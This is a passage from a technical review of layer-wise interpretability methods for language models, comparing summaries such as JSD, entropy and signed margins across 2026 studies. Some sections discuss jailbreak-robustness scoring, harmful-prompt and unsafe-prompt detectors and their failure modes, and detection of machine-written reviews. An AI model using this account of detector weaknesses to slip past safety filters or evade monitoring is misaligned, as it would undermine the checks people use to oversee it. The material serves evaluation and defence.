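The JSD can detect differences that a mean angle hides, but it has no sign, so it could be the same whether the jailbreak paths all moved away from the benign subspace or all moved back towards it.

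Lin and colleagues then combine two ratios of these divergences, with equal weights, into one score per model. Across more than 40 models, the scores ranked the models much as conventional attack tests did, using less than 1% of the tokens and running time. This is good evidence for N-GLARE as an efficient screening tool. To find out why a model scores badly, an analyst has to go back to the angle distributions.

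### Fixed descriptors of a path

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) asked whether the residual stream's path through the layers shows if an answer is correct. They joined each question to one candidate answer, ran the model on the combined text, and recorded the residual stream at every token after every layer. They first tried to separate correct from incorrect answers with fixed geometric descriptors.

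The table defines each descriptor in terms of the update vectors uₖ and gives its values for a two-dimensional path with updates (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 2).

| Descriptor | Formula | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | vₖ = ‖uₖ‖ | 3, 4, 2 |
| Acceleration | aₖ = vₖ − vₖ₋₁ | 1, −2 |
| Jerk | jₖ = aₖ − aₖ₋₁ | −3 |
| Directional curvature | uₖ · uₖ₋₁ / (‖uₖ‖ ‖uₖ₋₁‖) | 0, 1 |
| Kinematic curvature | ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖ / ‖uₖ‖² | 0.31, 0.50 |
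| Arc length | Σ ‖uₖ‖ | 9 |

The two curvatures are easy to misread. Directional curvature is the cosine between successive updates, so it is 1 for a straight path and −1 for a reversal, although Damirchi and colleagues describe a higher value as a more abrupt turn. Kinematic curvature also responds to changes of speed. In the example, it is highest at the last step, where the path continues straight but slows down. Kinematic curvature also depends on scale, because doubling every vector halves it.

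All six descriptors leave out the direction of the path as a whole. The updates (3, 0), (0, −4) and (0, −2) give the same values as those in the table. If the second coordinate favours Paris when positive and London when negative, the two paths end with different answers.

On Llama 3.1 8B, velocity separated correct from incorrect candidates better than the other descriptors. On some of the four benchmarks it beat the model's own accuracy, measured by choosing the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability, but no descriptor matched that accuracy consistently. The results on Qwen 2.5 14B were even less consistent. Damirchi and colleagues write that the descriptors generally beat guessing there, except on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and that none came near the model's own accuracy. That last claim contradicts the caption of the corresponding plot, which puts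 velocity above the model itself.

They also tried using only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or the average state over tokens. Every variation made the results worse.

### A classifier trained on the whole path

Damirchi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the update vectors themselves. They arranged the updates in one sequence, ordered by token and then by layer within each token. For a 40-token text in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, that makes 1,280 vectors of 4,096 entries each. The classifier is an LSTM, a small neural network (about 4.8 million parameters) that reads the sequence one vector at a time and keeps a running summary. It outputs a probability that the candidate is correct.

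They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the middle layer's state at the answer's last token. The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, on the dataset used for training and averaged over eight others.

| Training data | Probe, same dataset | LSTM, same dataset | Probe, other datasets | LSTM, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 75.3 | 82.2 | 70.5 | 79.3 |
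| ARC-Easy | 84.0 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.2 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 85.1 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| HellaSwag | 88.6 | 92.5 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| CosmosQA | 81.6 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| SocialIQA | 69.3 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 64.9 |

The LSTM beats the probe on the training dataset in five of eight rows and on the other datasets in all eight, by an average of 5.7 points. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning has a geometric signature that carries over between tasks. They add that the LSTM loses to the probe in only a few cases, and by small margins.

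Their full results by test set do not support that last claim. The LSTM loses in 26 of the 64 transfers from one dataset to another, six times by more than 10 points. Its average lead comes almost entirely from two test sets, StoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right ending to a short story, and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. It wins all 15 transfers to these two and 23 of the other 49, where its average lead is 0.8 points.

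The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge reaches 96.9% on BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ itself reaches only 85.1%, which is odd enough to need checking.

Results on Qwen 2.5 14B are stronger, though they cover only three training sets and four test sets. The LSTM's lead on other datasets is between 9 and 17 points and doesn't depend on StoryCloze alone. After training on ARC-Easy, for example, the LSTM beats the probe by 7 points on OpenBookQA and by 9 on ARC-Challenge.

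Damirchi and colleagues also trained the classifiers on RealToxicityPrompts to detect toxic text and tested them on ToxiGen, where the toxicity is often implicit. They included an LSTM that reads the states hₖ instead of the updates.

| Accuracy on ToxiGen (%) | Probe | LSTM on states | LSTM on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.6 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
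| Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) | 75.2 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

The sequence clearly helps here, with gains of 5 to 19 points over the probe. The case for updates over states is weaker, since updates lead by only 0.7 points on average. On the standard RealToxicityPrompts test set, states did better in all four models, by 2 to 9 points.

One would expect a small difference because the states are running sums of the updates, so the two inputs contain almost the same information. The choice between them mainly affects what the LSTM learns most easily.

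Damirchi and colleagues also varied the classifier's input in the question-answering task. The table gives average accuracy on the other datasets for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Input and classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, linear probe | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| One layer at all tokens, LSTM | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| All layers at the last token, LSTM | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
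| All updates with their order discarded, feed-forward network | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All updates in order, LSTM | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All states in order, LSTM | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to a layer-wise analysis because it follows one token through the network. It beats the probe by 3 and 5 points, although some of that gain may come from the LSTM being a more flexible classifier than a linear probe.

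The order of the updates seems to matter too. Discarding it lowers the score by between 3.6 and 6.1 points, but the version without order is also a different kind of network. Training the same LSTM on shuffled sequences would separate the effect of order from the effect of changing the network.

### Direction or training

Damirchi and colleagues argue that the descriptors fail because they leave out direction. In their view, lengths and their rates of change discard the information in the update vectors, and the LSTM recovers it. But the experiments also differ in a second way, because the LSTM learns from labelled examples while the descriptors are fixed rules.

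| | Lengths and angles only | Full update vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Inconsistent results | Not reported |
| Trained classifier | Not reported | Better than a probe on average |

The missing experiment at the bottom left would train the same LSTM on the sequence of velocities and directional curvatures, which is two numbers per step instead of 4,096. If its accuracy on other datasets came near 79% after training on ARC-Challenge, training would explain most of the gap and direction very little. If the accuracy stayed much lower, the case for direction would be far stronger. Damirchi and colleagues knew the correct answers in advance when they assessed the descriptors, but they did not fit millions of parameters to those answers.

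Even a decisive result would not show what the classifier has learned. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric features it uses remain implicit. It might detect something about the reasoning or about how wrong answers tend to be worded. For StoryCloze, one could test this by giving the model the endings without their stories. If the classifier stayed accurate, it couldn't be judging whether the ending follows from the story.

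The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the features the classifier detects. Damirchi and colleagues propose to test this by changing parts of the computation and measuring the effect on the classifier's score, but they leave it to future work. Their abstract is also more cautious in the version published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, where "structural patterns" replaces the preprint's "geometric invariants".

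### Six numbers per layer

A classifier can also learn from a few signed numbers per layer, a compromise between one scalar and thousands of coordinates. Lee and Yoshinaga did this in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* for models asked whether a statement is true or false. They presented the work, which was not peer reviewed, at a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026.

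One method decodes each layer with the logit lens and keeps the logits of six words: True, Yes, Correct, False, No and Incorrect. Each value is an average over variants of the word, with or without capitals and a leading space. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 192 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the state at a single layer. A small network learns to predict from these numbers whether the statement is true.

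Lee and Yoshinaga tested the network on topics it had not seen in training, using 6,084 statements from six domains. They compared it with an identical network trained on hidden states from the best layer. The six-word version was 0.2 percentage points more accurate on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3 to 2.0 points less accurate on five other models.

So training on only a few numbers can work well, which makes the experiment missing from *Truth as a Trajectory* more interesting. This result doesn't replace that experiment, because the numbers used here have a direction and show which answer gained. They also suit this task because the prompt tells the model to reply "True" or "False".

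The trajectories are also easier to read than an LSTM's internal summary. Lee and Yoshinaga found that affirmative words tend to rise first, whatever the model's final answer. When the model judges a statement wrongly, the gap between affirmative and negative words is narrower, and the ranks of the words for the answer it doesn't choose vary more.

They interpret that variation as volatility within the model, but their plots show the spread across examples. The spread would also be wide if the model's prediction moved away from "True" in a single step on each of ten examples, at ten different layers, without ever reversing. Measuring volatility requires counting the reversals in each example before averaging.

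### Correct answers that have not settled

The first version of *The Shape of Wisdom*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, classifies answers by their individual trajectories. (The current version contains the later study of recurring answers described above.) Rana put 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to three models, which gives 9,000 trajectories. Three quantities describe each one:

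- the margin δₖ, the correct option's lead in logits at layer k, which is negative when it trails
- the change of margin, gₖ = δₖ₊₁ − δₖ
- the distance from a flip, |δₖ|

If the margin goes from −0.5 to 0.4 to 1.5, its changes are 0.9 and 1.1, and its distances from a flip are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.5. All three quantities come from the same signed number at each layer. They reveal little about switches between two wrong options, because the margin can stay negative throughout.

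Rana's code measures stability over the last eight layers and requires a distance of at least 0.3 logits from a flip. This is a low threshold, since a lead of 0.3 logits between two options means probabilities of 57% and 43%. Sorting the examples by stability and correctness gives four groups.

| | Stable, correct | Stable, wrong | Unstable, correct | Unstable, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 392 | 476 | 1,618 | 514 |
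| Llama 3.1 8B | 986 | 417 | 862 | 735 |
| Mistral 7B | 333 | 204 | 1,310 | 1,153 |
| All three | 1,711 | 1,097 | 3,790 | 2,402 |

Rana's main finding is that the largest group of trajectories, 42% of the total, is correct but unstable. This group is the largest for Qwen and Mistral, but for Llama stable correct answers are the most common.

Answers labelled "unstable" may often have only settled late. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the eight-layer window starts 71% of the way through the network. If the correct option takes the lead at layer 23 and keeps it, the answer still counts as unstable. This case is realistic, because answers in Rana's later study became readable at up to 71% of depth. Rana's published data record when trajectories enter, leave and re-enter an answer's region, which could distinguish answers that settled late from those that fluctuated.

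Pooling the models also hides how stability relates to accuracy. Across all three, 61% of stable answers and 61% of unstable answers are correct, because opposite patterns in different models cancel out. In Qwen, only 45% of stable answers are correct, compared with 76% of unstable ones. Stable answers are correct more often than unstable ones in Llama (70% to 54%) and Mistral (62% to 53%).

A settled answer can therefore be wrong. *Prune to Probe* (2026) also found this when it looked for points in a model's written reasoning where the answer had stabilised. In two test populations, its rule accepted 190 answers as settled, of which 71 (37%) were wrong. About half of all trajectories ended correctly, so stability was somewhat informative there, but far from a guarantee of correctness.

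Rana also traced 600 questions per model to see what moves the margin. In stable correct cases, the attention parts of the layers pushed towards the correct option on average, while the feed-forward parts did not. Deleting text that supported the answer lowered the margin, and deleting distracting text raised it. The deletions are better evidence about causes than the averages are, because they show how the margin responds when the input changes.

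## How much richer summaries add, and when one number is enough

Keeping more than one number per layer takes more storage, requires more labels or makes the results harder to read. Ying and colleagues measured the benefit of the extra numbers by adding summaries to a layer profile a few at a time and recording how much a classifier improved at each stage.

### Adding spread to the average

Their task was to identify the author of a peer review, either a human or one of seven language models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5. They gave the paper and its review to a separate model, the scorer, and computed the JSD of every layer transition at every token of the review, which they call Belief-Trajectory Energy. This produced a table for each review, with a row per token and a column per layer transition. They reduced each column to between 1 and 11 numbers and used logistic regression to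 predict the author from them.

The table gives the percentage of machine-written reviews that the classifier attributed correctly. Guessing would give 12.5%. For the "same conferences" columns, Ying and colleagues trained and tested on different papers from the same eight conferences. For the "new conferences" columns, they trained on one conference and tested on the other seven.

| Numbers kept for each layer | Total | Llama scorer, same conferences | Qwen scorer, same conferences | Llama scorer, new conferences | Qwen scorer, new conferences |
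|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 32 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 82.9 |
| + standard deviation and 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 160 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 77.9 | 87.1 |
| + mean in each quarter of the review | 288 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 76.4 | 87.0 |
| + correlation between neighbouring tokens, and mean of the highest tenth | 352 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 77.1 | 86.6 |

On the same conferences, the extra numbers cut the error rate from 13.6% to 6.8% with the Llama scorer and from 8.7% to 4.4% with Qwen. Most of the gain comes from the standard deviation and percentiles, which add 5.4 of the 6.8 points for Llama and 3.1 of the 4.3 for Qwen. Having more features does not fully explain the gain, because the means of the four quarters, 128 numbers in total, only cut the error rates to 11.4% and 7.4%.

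The numbers that describe position in the review don't help on new conferences. The standard deviation and percentiles still raise accuracy there by 5.8 and 4.2 points, but everything added after them slightly lowers it. The classifiers had less training data here, so the longer lists of features may have caused overfitting. For a new dataset, a standard deviation and a few percentiles per layer are therefore a sensible first addition to the mean.

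The choice of scorer matters about as much as the choice of summary, since the classifier does nearly as well with Qwen's 32 means as with Llama's 160 numbers. The same holds for human reviews, which the table leaves out. Adding the standard deviation and percentiles raises the share that the classifier recognises from 85.6% to 93.3% with Llama, but leaves it at about 98% with Qwen.

All 352 numbers come from JSD, which has no sign. The experiment therefore measures what averaging over tokens loses, but doesn't test whether the direction of the updates would help. To test this, one could replace each JSD with the change in log-probability of the token that comes next in the review, then compute the same summaries. Both versions would have the same number of features, so a difference in accuracy would come from the choice of measure.

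### What the layer profile already distinguishes

The plain profile of 32 means works very well for the simpler task of separating human-written from machine-written reviews. With all seven generators in the training data, Ying and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.968 with the Llama scorer and 0.998 with Qwen. Rescaling every profile to the same mean and standard deviation across layers lowers these only to 0.955 and 0.997. Most of the useful information therefore lies in how much each layer revises the prediction relative to the others, which a single average over depth would discard.

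These detectors can fail badly on text from models they were not trained on. Ying and colleagues trained one on reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the Llama scorer, its AUROC was at least 0.98 on new reviews by those models, but 0.109 on reviews by Claude Opus 5. In 89% of pairs, the detector rated the human review as more machine-like than the Opus 5 review.

The cause is a change in the texts. Reviews by the three older models produce smaller revisions in the scorer than human reviews do. This gap narrows for newer models and reverses for Opus 5, especially in the middle and final layers. When the gap reverses, a classifier that has learned to associate small revisions with machine-written text is consistently wrong.

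Some of these failures also depend on the training sample, which contained only 162 pairs of reviews. With the Qwen scorer and rescaled profiles, the AUROC on Opus 5 was 0.154 after training on ICLR 2021 papers and 0.768 after training on NeurIPS 2021 papers. With Llama and the original profiles, it stayed below 0.14 in both cases.

### One score for difficulty

Ying and colleagues also tested a single number per text, without a classifier. They gave the scorer a problem and its official solution, then averaged the JSD over the solution's tokens and over layers 12–19 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the rank correlation between this score and the problem's labelled difficulty, for this and other ranges of layers.

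| Problems | Layers 0–7 | Layers 12–19 | Layers 24–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| ProofWriter (logical proofs) | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| StepGame (spatial reasoning) | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| SpaRTUN (spatial reasoning) | 0.11 | 0.66 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| Three mathematics benchmarks, from easy to hard | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

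Within a benchmark, the middle layers give correlations of 0.33 to 0.66, which is useful for a score that needs no training. The mean over all layers is much worse on three of the four benchmarks because the middle and late layers have opposite relationships with difficulty. On StepGame, harder questions tend to have larger revisions in the middle layers and much smaller ones in the late layers, so the two effects nearly cancel in the mean. Averaging over layers can hide opposite effects, just as averaging over examples can.

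Ying and colleagues saw a similar opposition between middle and late layers when they disrupted the responses but left the problems unchanged. Disrupted responses tended to have lower JSD in the middle layers and much higher JSD in the last few, so a high value near the output need not mean a hard problem. They chose the middle layers for this reason. Only the middle layers and layers 0–7 have a positive correlation in every row, and the correlations within benchmarks are weaker in layers 0–7. On StepGame, however, the late layers track difficulty far more closely than the middle layers do, though their correlation is negative.

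On MATH-500, solution length explains part of the correlation between score and difficulty, because harder problems have longer solutions and longer solutions have higher scores. Controlling for solution length reduces the correlation from 0.44 to 0.21, and also controlling for problem length reduces it to 0.15. The number of tokens in the solution correlates more strongly with difficulty than the score does, at 0.51. Ying and colleagues report this control only for MATH-500, though solutions on the other benchmarks probably also get longer as the number of reasoning steps grows.

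The score also depends on the scorer's training data. Three of the five scorers gave lower scores to MATH-500 than to GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. To test whether familiarity could cause this reversal, Ying and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 9,704 solutions to other problems from the same source as MATH-500. The score fell by 22% on MATH-500 and 17% on GSM8K, enough to reverse their order. Familiarity can therefore cause the reversal, but the experiment does not show that it did so in the original three models.

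The score may not work on every model of similar size. For OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, the score's correlation with difficulty on MATH-500 is only 0.03. Before ranking texts this way, an analyst should check the scorer on a sample with known difficulty and compare the result with text length.

### When ignoring the token is useful

Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. That loses information about a single example, but it can be an advantage when different examples have different answers. In the earlier dataset, where Paris, London and Rome are each the right answer to a third of the questions, updates such as (2, −1, −1) for Paris cancel in the mean. But if the probabilities start equal, entropy falls by 0.732 in every example, so the average falls by the same amount. An analyst can therefore use entropy to tell whether the layer makes the model more certain,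 without knowing or aligning the answers.

Ali and colleagues chose entropy for this property and used it to compare models with different vocabularies. They computed entropy profiles for 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and found that the profiles clustered by family more than by size. Within a family, the profiles lined up when depth was measured as a fraction of total layers.

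They then asked whether a model's entropy profile differs between tasks. Their 2,400 prompts combined a short children's story with an instruction to continue it, count its words, or identify its subject or main idea. To reduce the influence of wording, they put the story before the instruction in some prompts and scrambled the story in some. A classifier that compared each profile with its most similar neighbours distinguished the three tasks with an AUROC of 94.8–98.4% across six models. In a second experiment, it distinguished poems, scientific texts and chat logs with an AUROC of about 98% in two models.

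The second result does not depend on the exact formula for entropy. Ali and colleagues repeated the analysis with two Rényi entropies, which have a parameter that controls how much weight the most probable tokens receive. The AUROC changed by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

They also compared parts of the profile on the task experiment, using Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers used | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
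| First | 68.3 |
| Middle | 78.8 |
| Last | 76.8 |
| First, middle and last | 86.1 |
| All | 90.5 |

The full profile adds nearly 14 points over the last layer alone, and three layers give about two-thirds of that gain. This is good evidence for keeping the depth axis even when each layer has only one number. It is weaker evidence for the usual layer profile, because Ali and colleagues mostly joined the profiles of successive tokens end to end instead of averaging them. The tasks also produce very different texts, such as a number or a story, so some of the difference between profiles may reflect what the model was writing.

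Entropy was less informative about whether an answer was right. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 67–74%.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the layers where entropy changes most matter for the model's answers. For each MMLU question, they skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, the layers with the largest falls, or randomly chosen layers. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the layers with the largest rises also hurt accuracy more than skipping those with the largest falls in three of the four Gemma models, but hurt it less in the fourth.

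This shows that a scalar profile can locate layers the model needs, but not that those layers are important because they expand the set of candidate tokens. In Llama models, entropy starts low and then reaches a long plateau, so the largest rise may fall in an early layer that all later layers rely on. Skipping random layers does not control for depth, so a fairer comparison would skip the neighbouring layers.

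### Trends across the tokens of a prompt

An average over tokens also discards their order. Suppose the entropy at one layer is 5, 4, 3 and 2 across the four tokens of one prompt, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 across those of another. Both prompts have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, but entropy falls throughout the first and rises throughout the second. Kendall's τ, used here as a rank correlation between entropy and token position, is −1 for the first prompt and +1 for the second.

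Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used such trends to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They computed entropy with the logit lens at eight layers of three models and compared averages with three measures of trend. One measure is the share of steps from one token to the next where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. The table gives the AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model, for harmful prompts from AdvBench and ordinary ones from UltraChat.

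| Summary of the entropies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Share of steps in the expected direction | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

In Qwen, the mean does better than Kendall's τ, so the abstract's claim that the mean and variance carry little signal is too strong for that model. The trend has the advantage of performing similarly in all three models, while the mean works well in only one.

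The comparison also uses a layer that favours the trends. Nikolenko and colleagues report this layer because their method worked best there on average, and they note that mean entropy is most informative at the final layer. It would be fairer to choose the best layer for each summary separately, using data outside the test set. At the final layer, Kendall's τ drops from 0.796 to 0.458 in Gemma, averaged over six pairs of datasets, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen.

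The method uses no classifier, but it still needs some labelled prompts to find the expected direction. Entropy falls along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rises in Gemma. Using the wrong direction would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

The trend seems to follow how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the AUROC of the third measure fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. All three values are below chance, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues draw the same conclusion about structure. They also acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy and leave a comparison with simple length-based detectors to future work.

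As with the peer reviews, the improvement comes from a better summary of unsigned numbers across tokens, and the study does not test the direction of layer updates.

### Position along a chosen direction

When labels are available, an analyst can reduce each layer to a signed number chosen for the question. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) does this to detect unsafe prompts in nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, it computes a margin from the residual stream at the last prompt token. The margin is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side.

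They computed three kinds of margin. The first compares the distances to the average safe state and the average unsafe state, the second compares the distances to the nearest examples of each class, and the third is the score of a linear classifier trained on that layer. They summarised each curve of margins with 13 numbers and trained a logistic regression on all 39.

The 13 numbers fall into three groups. Level features, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side, describe where the curve lies. Drift features add up the movements towards the unsafe side. Shape features include the total distance moved and the first layer where the curve crosses the boundary.

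Curves with the same drift can have different levels. For example, the margins (6, 5, 3, 2), (2, 1, −1, −2) and (−1, −2, −4, −5) each fall by 1, 2 and then 1, so all three drift by 4 towards the unsafe side. But the first curve is safe at every layer, the second becomes unsafe halfway through, and the third is unsafe at every layer.

| Features used | Number | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
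|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 21 | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Drift | 6 | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape | 12 | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| All | 39 | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Level features alone match the full set's AUROC. This may be partly because Sim and Park counted the net change from first to last layer as a level feature. Even so, the details of how the margin moves between layers add almost nothing.

The summaries are not essential either. A logistic regression on the linear classifier's margins at every layer reaches an AUROC of 0.954, only slightly more than the 0.941 of the best single layer. The difference is larger at the low false-alarm rates a safety filter needs. When 5% of safe prompts are wrongly flagged, the best single layer catches 68.6% of unsafe prompts, the margins from all layers together catch 74.7%, and all 39 features catch 75.0%.

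Sim and Park also trained a version of the LSTM from *Truth as a Trajectory* on the full update vectors at the last prompt token. It reached 0.945 on the same benchmarks and 0.897 on new ones, no better than the margins on either. But the margins have a direction, like Lee and Yoshinaga's word logits, so this comparison doesn't replace the experiment missing from *Truth as a Trajectory*. The result supports using one number per layer only when the number is signed, the question has two possible answers, and labels exist to find the direction.

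The simplest margin, the distances to the two class averages, performed best on unfamiliar data. On the three hardest benchmarks, each left out of training in turn, it gave an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.825 for the linear classifiers and 0.821 for all 39 features. On familiar benchmarks, it was the weakest of the three margins, at 0.883. A summary chosen for its accuracy on familiar data can therefore be the wrong choice for new data, even when the alternatives have the same number of features.

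### More layers or more tokens

An analyst who can record only a fixed number of values can follow a few tokens through every layer or many tokens at one layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these options in three models that answer questions about images. They asked each model for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in the picture, and trained simple probes to recover other facts about the image from different parts of the model's computation.

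The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. The trajectory tracks the tokens "Yes" and "No" through the layers using the tuned lens. The third row uses the same number of values, taken from the highest logits in the final layer.

| Source of the numbers | Colour of the object (accuracy) | Size of the object (accuracy) | Position of the object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
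|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the best layer | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Trajectory of two tokens | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| The same number of final logits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Two final logits | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.00 |

Tracking two tokens' logits through the layers preserves much more information than recording only their final logits. But recording more tokens' logits at the last layer preserves a similar amount, so a trajectory is not necessarily the richest summary for its size. The residual stream preserves the most, though it contains thousands of numbers.

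The kind of probe can change this comparison. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested whether the two-token trajectory reveals that a photograph contains a person when the question is about something else. In the same Llama model, a linear probe was right 69% of the time on the trajectory and 76% on the final logits. A small convolutional network, which can detect patterns across neighbouring layers, was right 90% of the time on the trajectory. The trajectory therefore contained information that the linear probe missed, so a low score for one summary may be due to the probe.

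These results concern what a summary reveals about the input. Final logits can't show when a prediction formed or which layer changed it, however many an analyst records. Answering those questions requires measurements at several depths.

### Matching the summary to the question

Richer summaries often add less computation than they appear to, because most of the computation goes into decoding, which KL, JSD and entropy all require. In the largest GPT-2, turning one residual-stream vector into logits takes 1,600 × 50,257, or about 80 million, multiplications. Decoding all 48 layers takes 3.9 billion, roughly 2.5 times as many as running the model on that token.

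Once the logits are computed, the mean update and the coherence require only two running totals per layer transition, one of the update vectors and one of their unit-length versions. At four bytes per number, these totals take about 20 megabytes for the whole model, however many examples the dataset has. An analyst who already computes a KL profile can therefore add direction and agreement with little extra computation or memory. Percentiles require storing one number per example and layer, which also takes little memory.

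Some summaries avoid the decoding. The margin between two chosen tokens requires only their two rows of the unembedding matrix, and a safety margin of the kind Sim and Park used can be computed without the matrix. The main requirement for the safety margin is labelled data.

| Question | Smallest adequate summary | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At which layers does the prediction change most? | JSD per transition, with its median and percentiles across examples | Decoding every layer | Movement back and forth looks like progress |
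| Does the model become more certain? | Entropy per layer | Decoding every layer | The model may become certain of a wrong answer |
| Does a layer favour a known answer? | Change in the answer's margin over a rival, with its spread across examples | Two logits per layer | The result depends on the rival chosen |
| Does a layer push all examples the same way? | Mean length of the updates, length of the mean update, and coherence | Decoding every layer, plus two running totals | The mix of answers in the dataset can determine the coherence |
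| Do examples settle at the same layer? | Histogram of commitment layers | Decoding every layer | A noisy readout makes examples seem to settle late |
| How difficult is a text for the model? | Mean JSD over a range of middle layers fixed in advance | Decoding those layers at every token | Text length and familiarity affect the score |
| Which known source produced a text? | Mean, standard deviation and three percentiles of JSD per layer | Decoding every layer at every token, plus labelled texts from each source | New sources can reverse the pattern |
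| Which of two labelled classes does a prompt belong to? | One signed margin per layer | Labelled prompts and a boundary for each layer | The boundary may not carry over to new data |
| What information about the input is available inside the model? | Residual stream at the best layer | Storing the states and training a probe for each property | The model may not use the information |

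## Checking a layer-wise result before relying on it

Suppose a layer profile peaks at layer 16, and an analyst wants to report that the model does something important there. The peak could come from a few unusual examples, the mix of texts, chance or the readout. The analyst can rule these out with some extra plots, examples and decoding. Removing the layer takes more work, but only an intervention of that kind tests whether the model depends on the layer.

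### Spread and subgroups

The first check is to plot the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles across examples at every layer transition, along with the mean and the curves of about twenty randomly chosen examples. If the mean lies outside the band between the 10th and 90th percentiles, a few examples are producing it. In the earlier case of 5 examples with a KL of 2.0 nats and 95 with zero, the mean is 0.1 but the 90th percentile is zero. Individual curves that rise much more steeply than the mean suggest that examples jump at different layers, which the percentiles don't show.

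The next step is to recompute the profile for each label, language and range of text lengths. A group that peaks at a different layer, or whose signed changes have the opposite sign, is a warning sign. Tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others, so an apparent effect of language may be an effect of length. Comparing languages within one range of token counts separates the two.

Splitting the examples into groups also produces false alarms. Three labels, six languages and three ranges of length make 54 groups, or 1,728 values over 32 transitions. Even if no group really differed, a test at the 5% level would flag about 86 of them. One can guard against this by shuffling the group labels among the examples many times and recording the largest difference over all groups and layers each time. A difference is convincing if it exceeds 95% of those maxima.

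### Resampling examples instead of tokens

Tokens from the same text tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tokens. With T tokens per example and a correlation of ρ between tokens of the same example, the variance of the overall mean grows by a factor of

1 + (T − 1)ρ

With 200 examples of 50 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1 between tokens in the same example, the variance of the mean is 5.9 times what it would be if all the tokens were independent. The 10,000 tokens give the same precision as about 1,700 independent ones, so error bars that assume independence are too narrow by a factor of 2.4.

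Resampling whole examples gives honest error bars without an estimate of ρ:

1. Draw N examples at random, with replacement, from the N in the dataset. Keep all the tokens and layers of each example together.
2. Recompute the whole profile and note where it peaks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each layer as the error band.

It is a warning sign if the peak moves to a different layer when the data are resampled. If it falls at layer 16 in only 400 of the 1,000 resamples, the data aren't enough to determine which layer it belongs to, however tall it looks in the original plot.

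Resampling should draw related prompts as a group. If the dataset contains each question in six languages, the six versions form one group, as do prompts that fill in the same template.

### Coherence that arises by chance

Coherence, the length of the mean unit update vector, is never quite zero in a finite sample, even when the examples have nothing in common. Squaring the sum of N unit vectors gives N terms in which a vector meets itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) terms that are cosines between different examples. For unrelated directions the cosines average about zero. Dividing by N² leaves C² ≈ 1/N, so the coherence expected by chance is about

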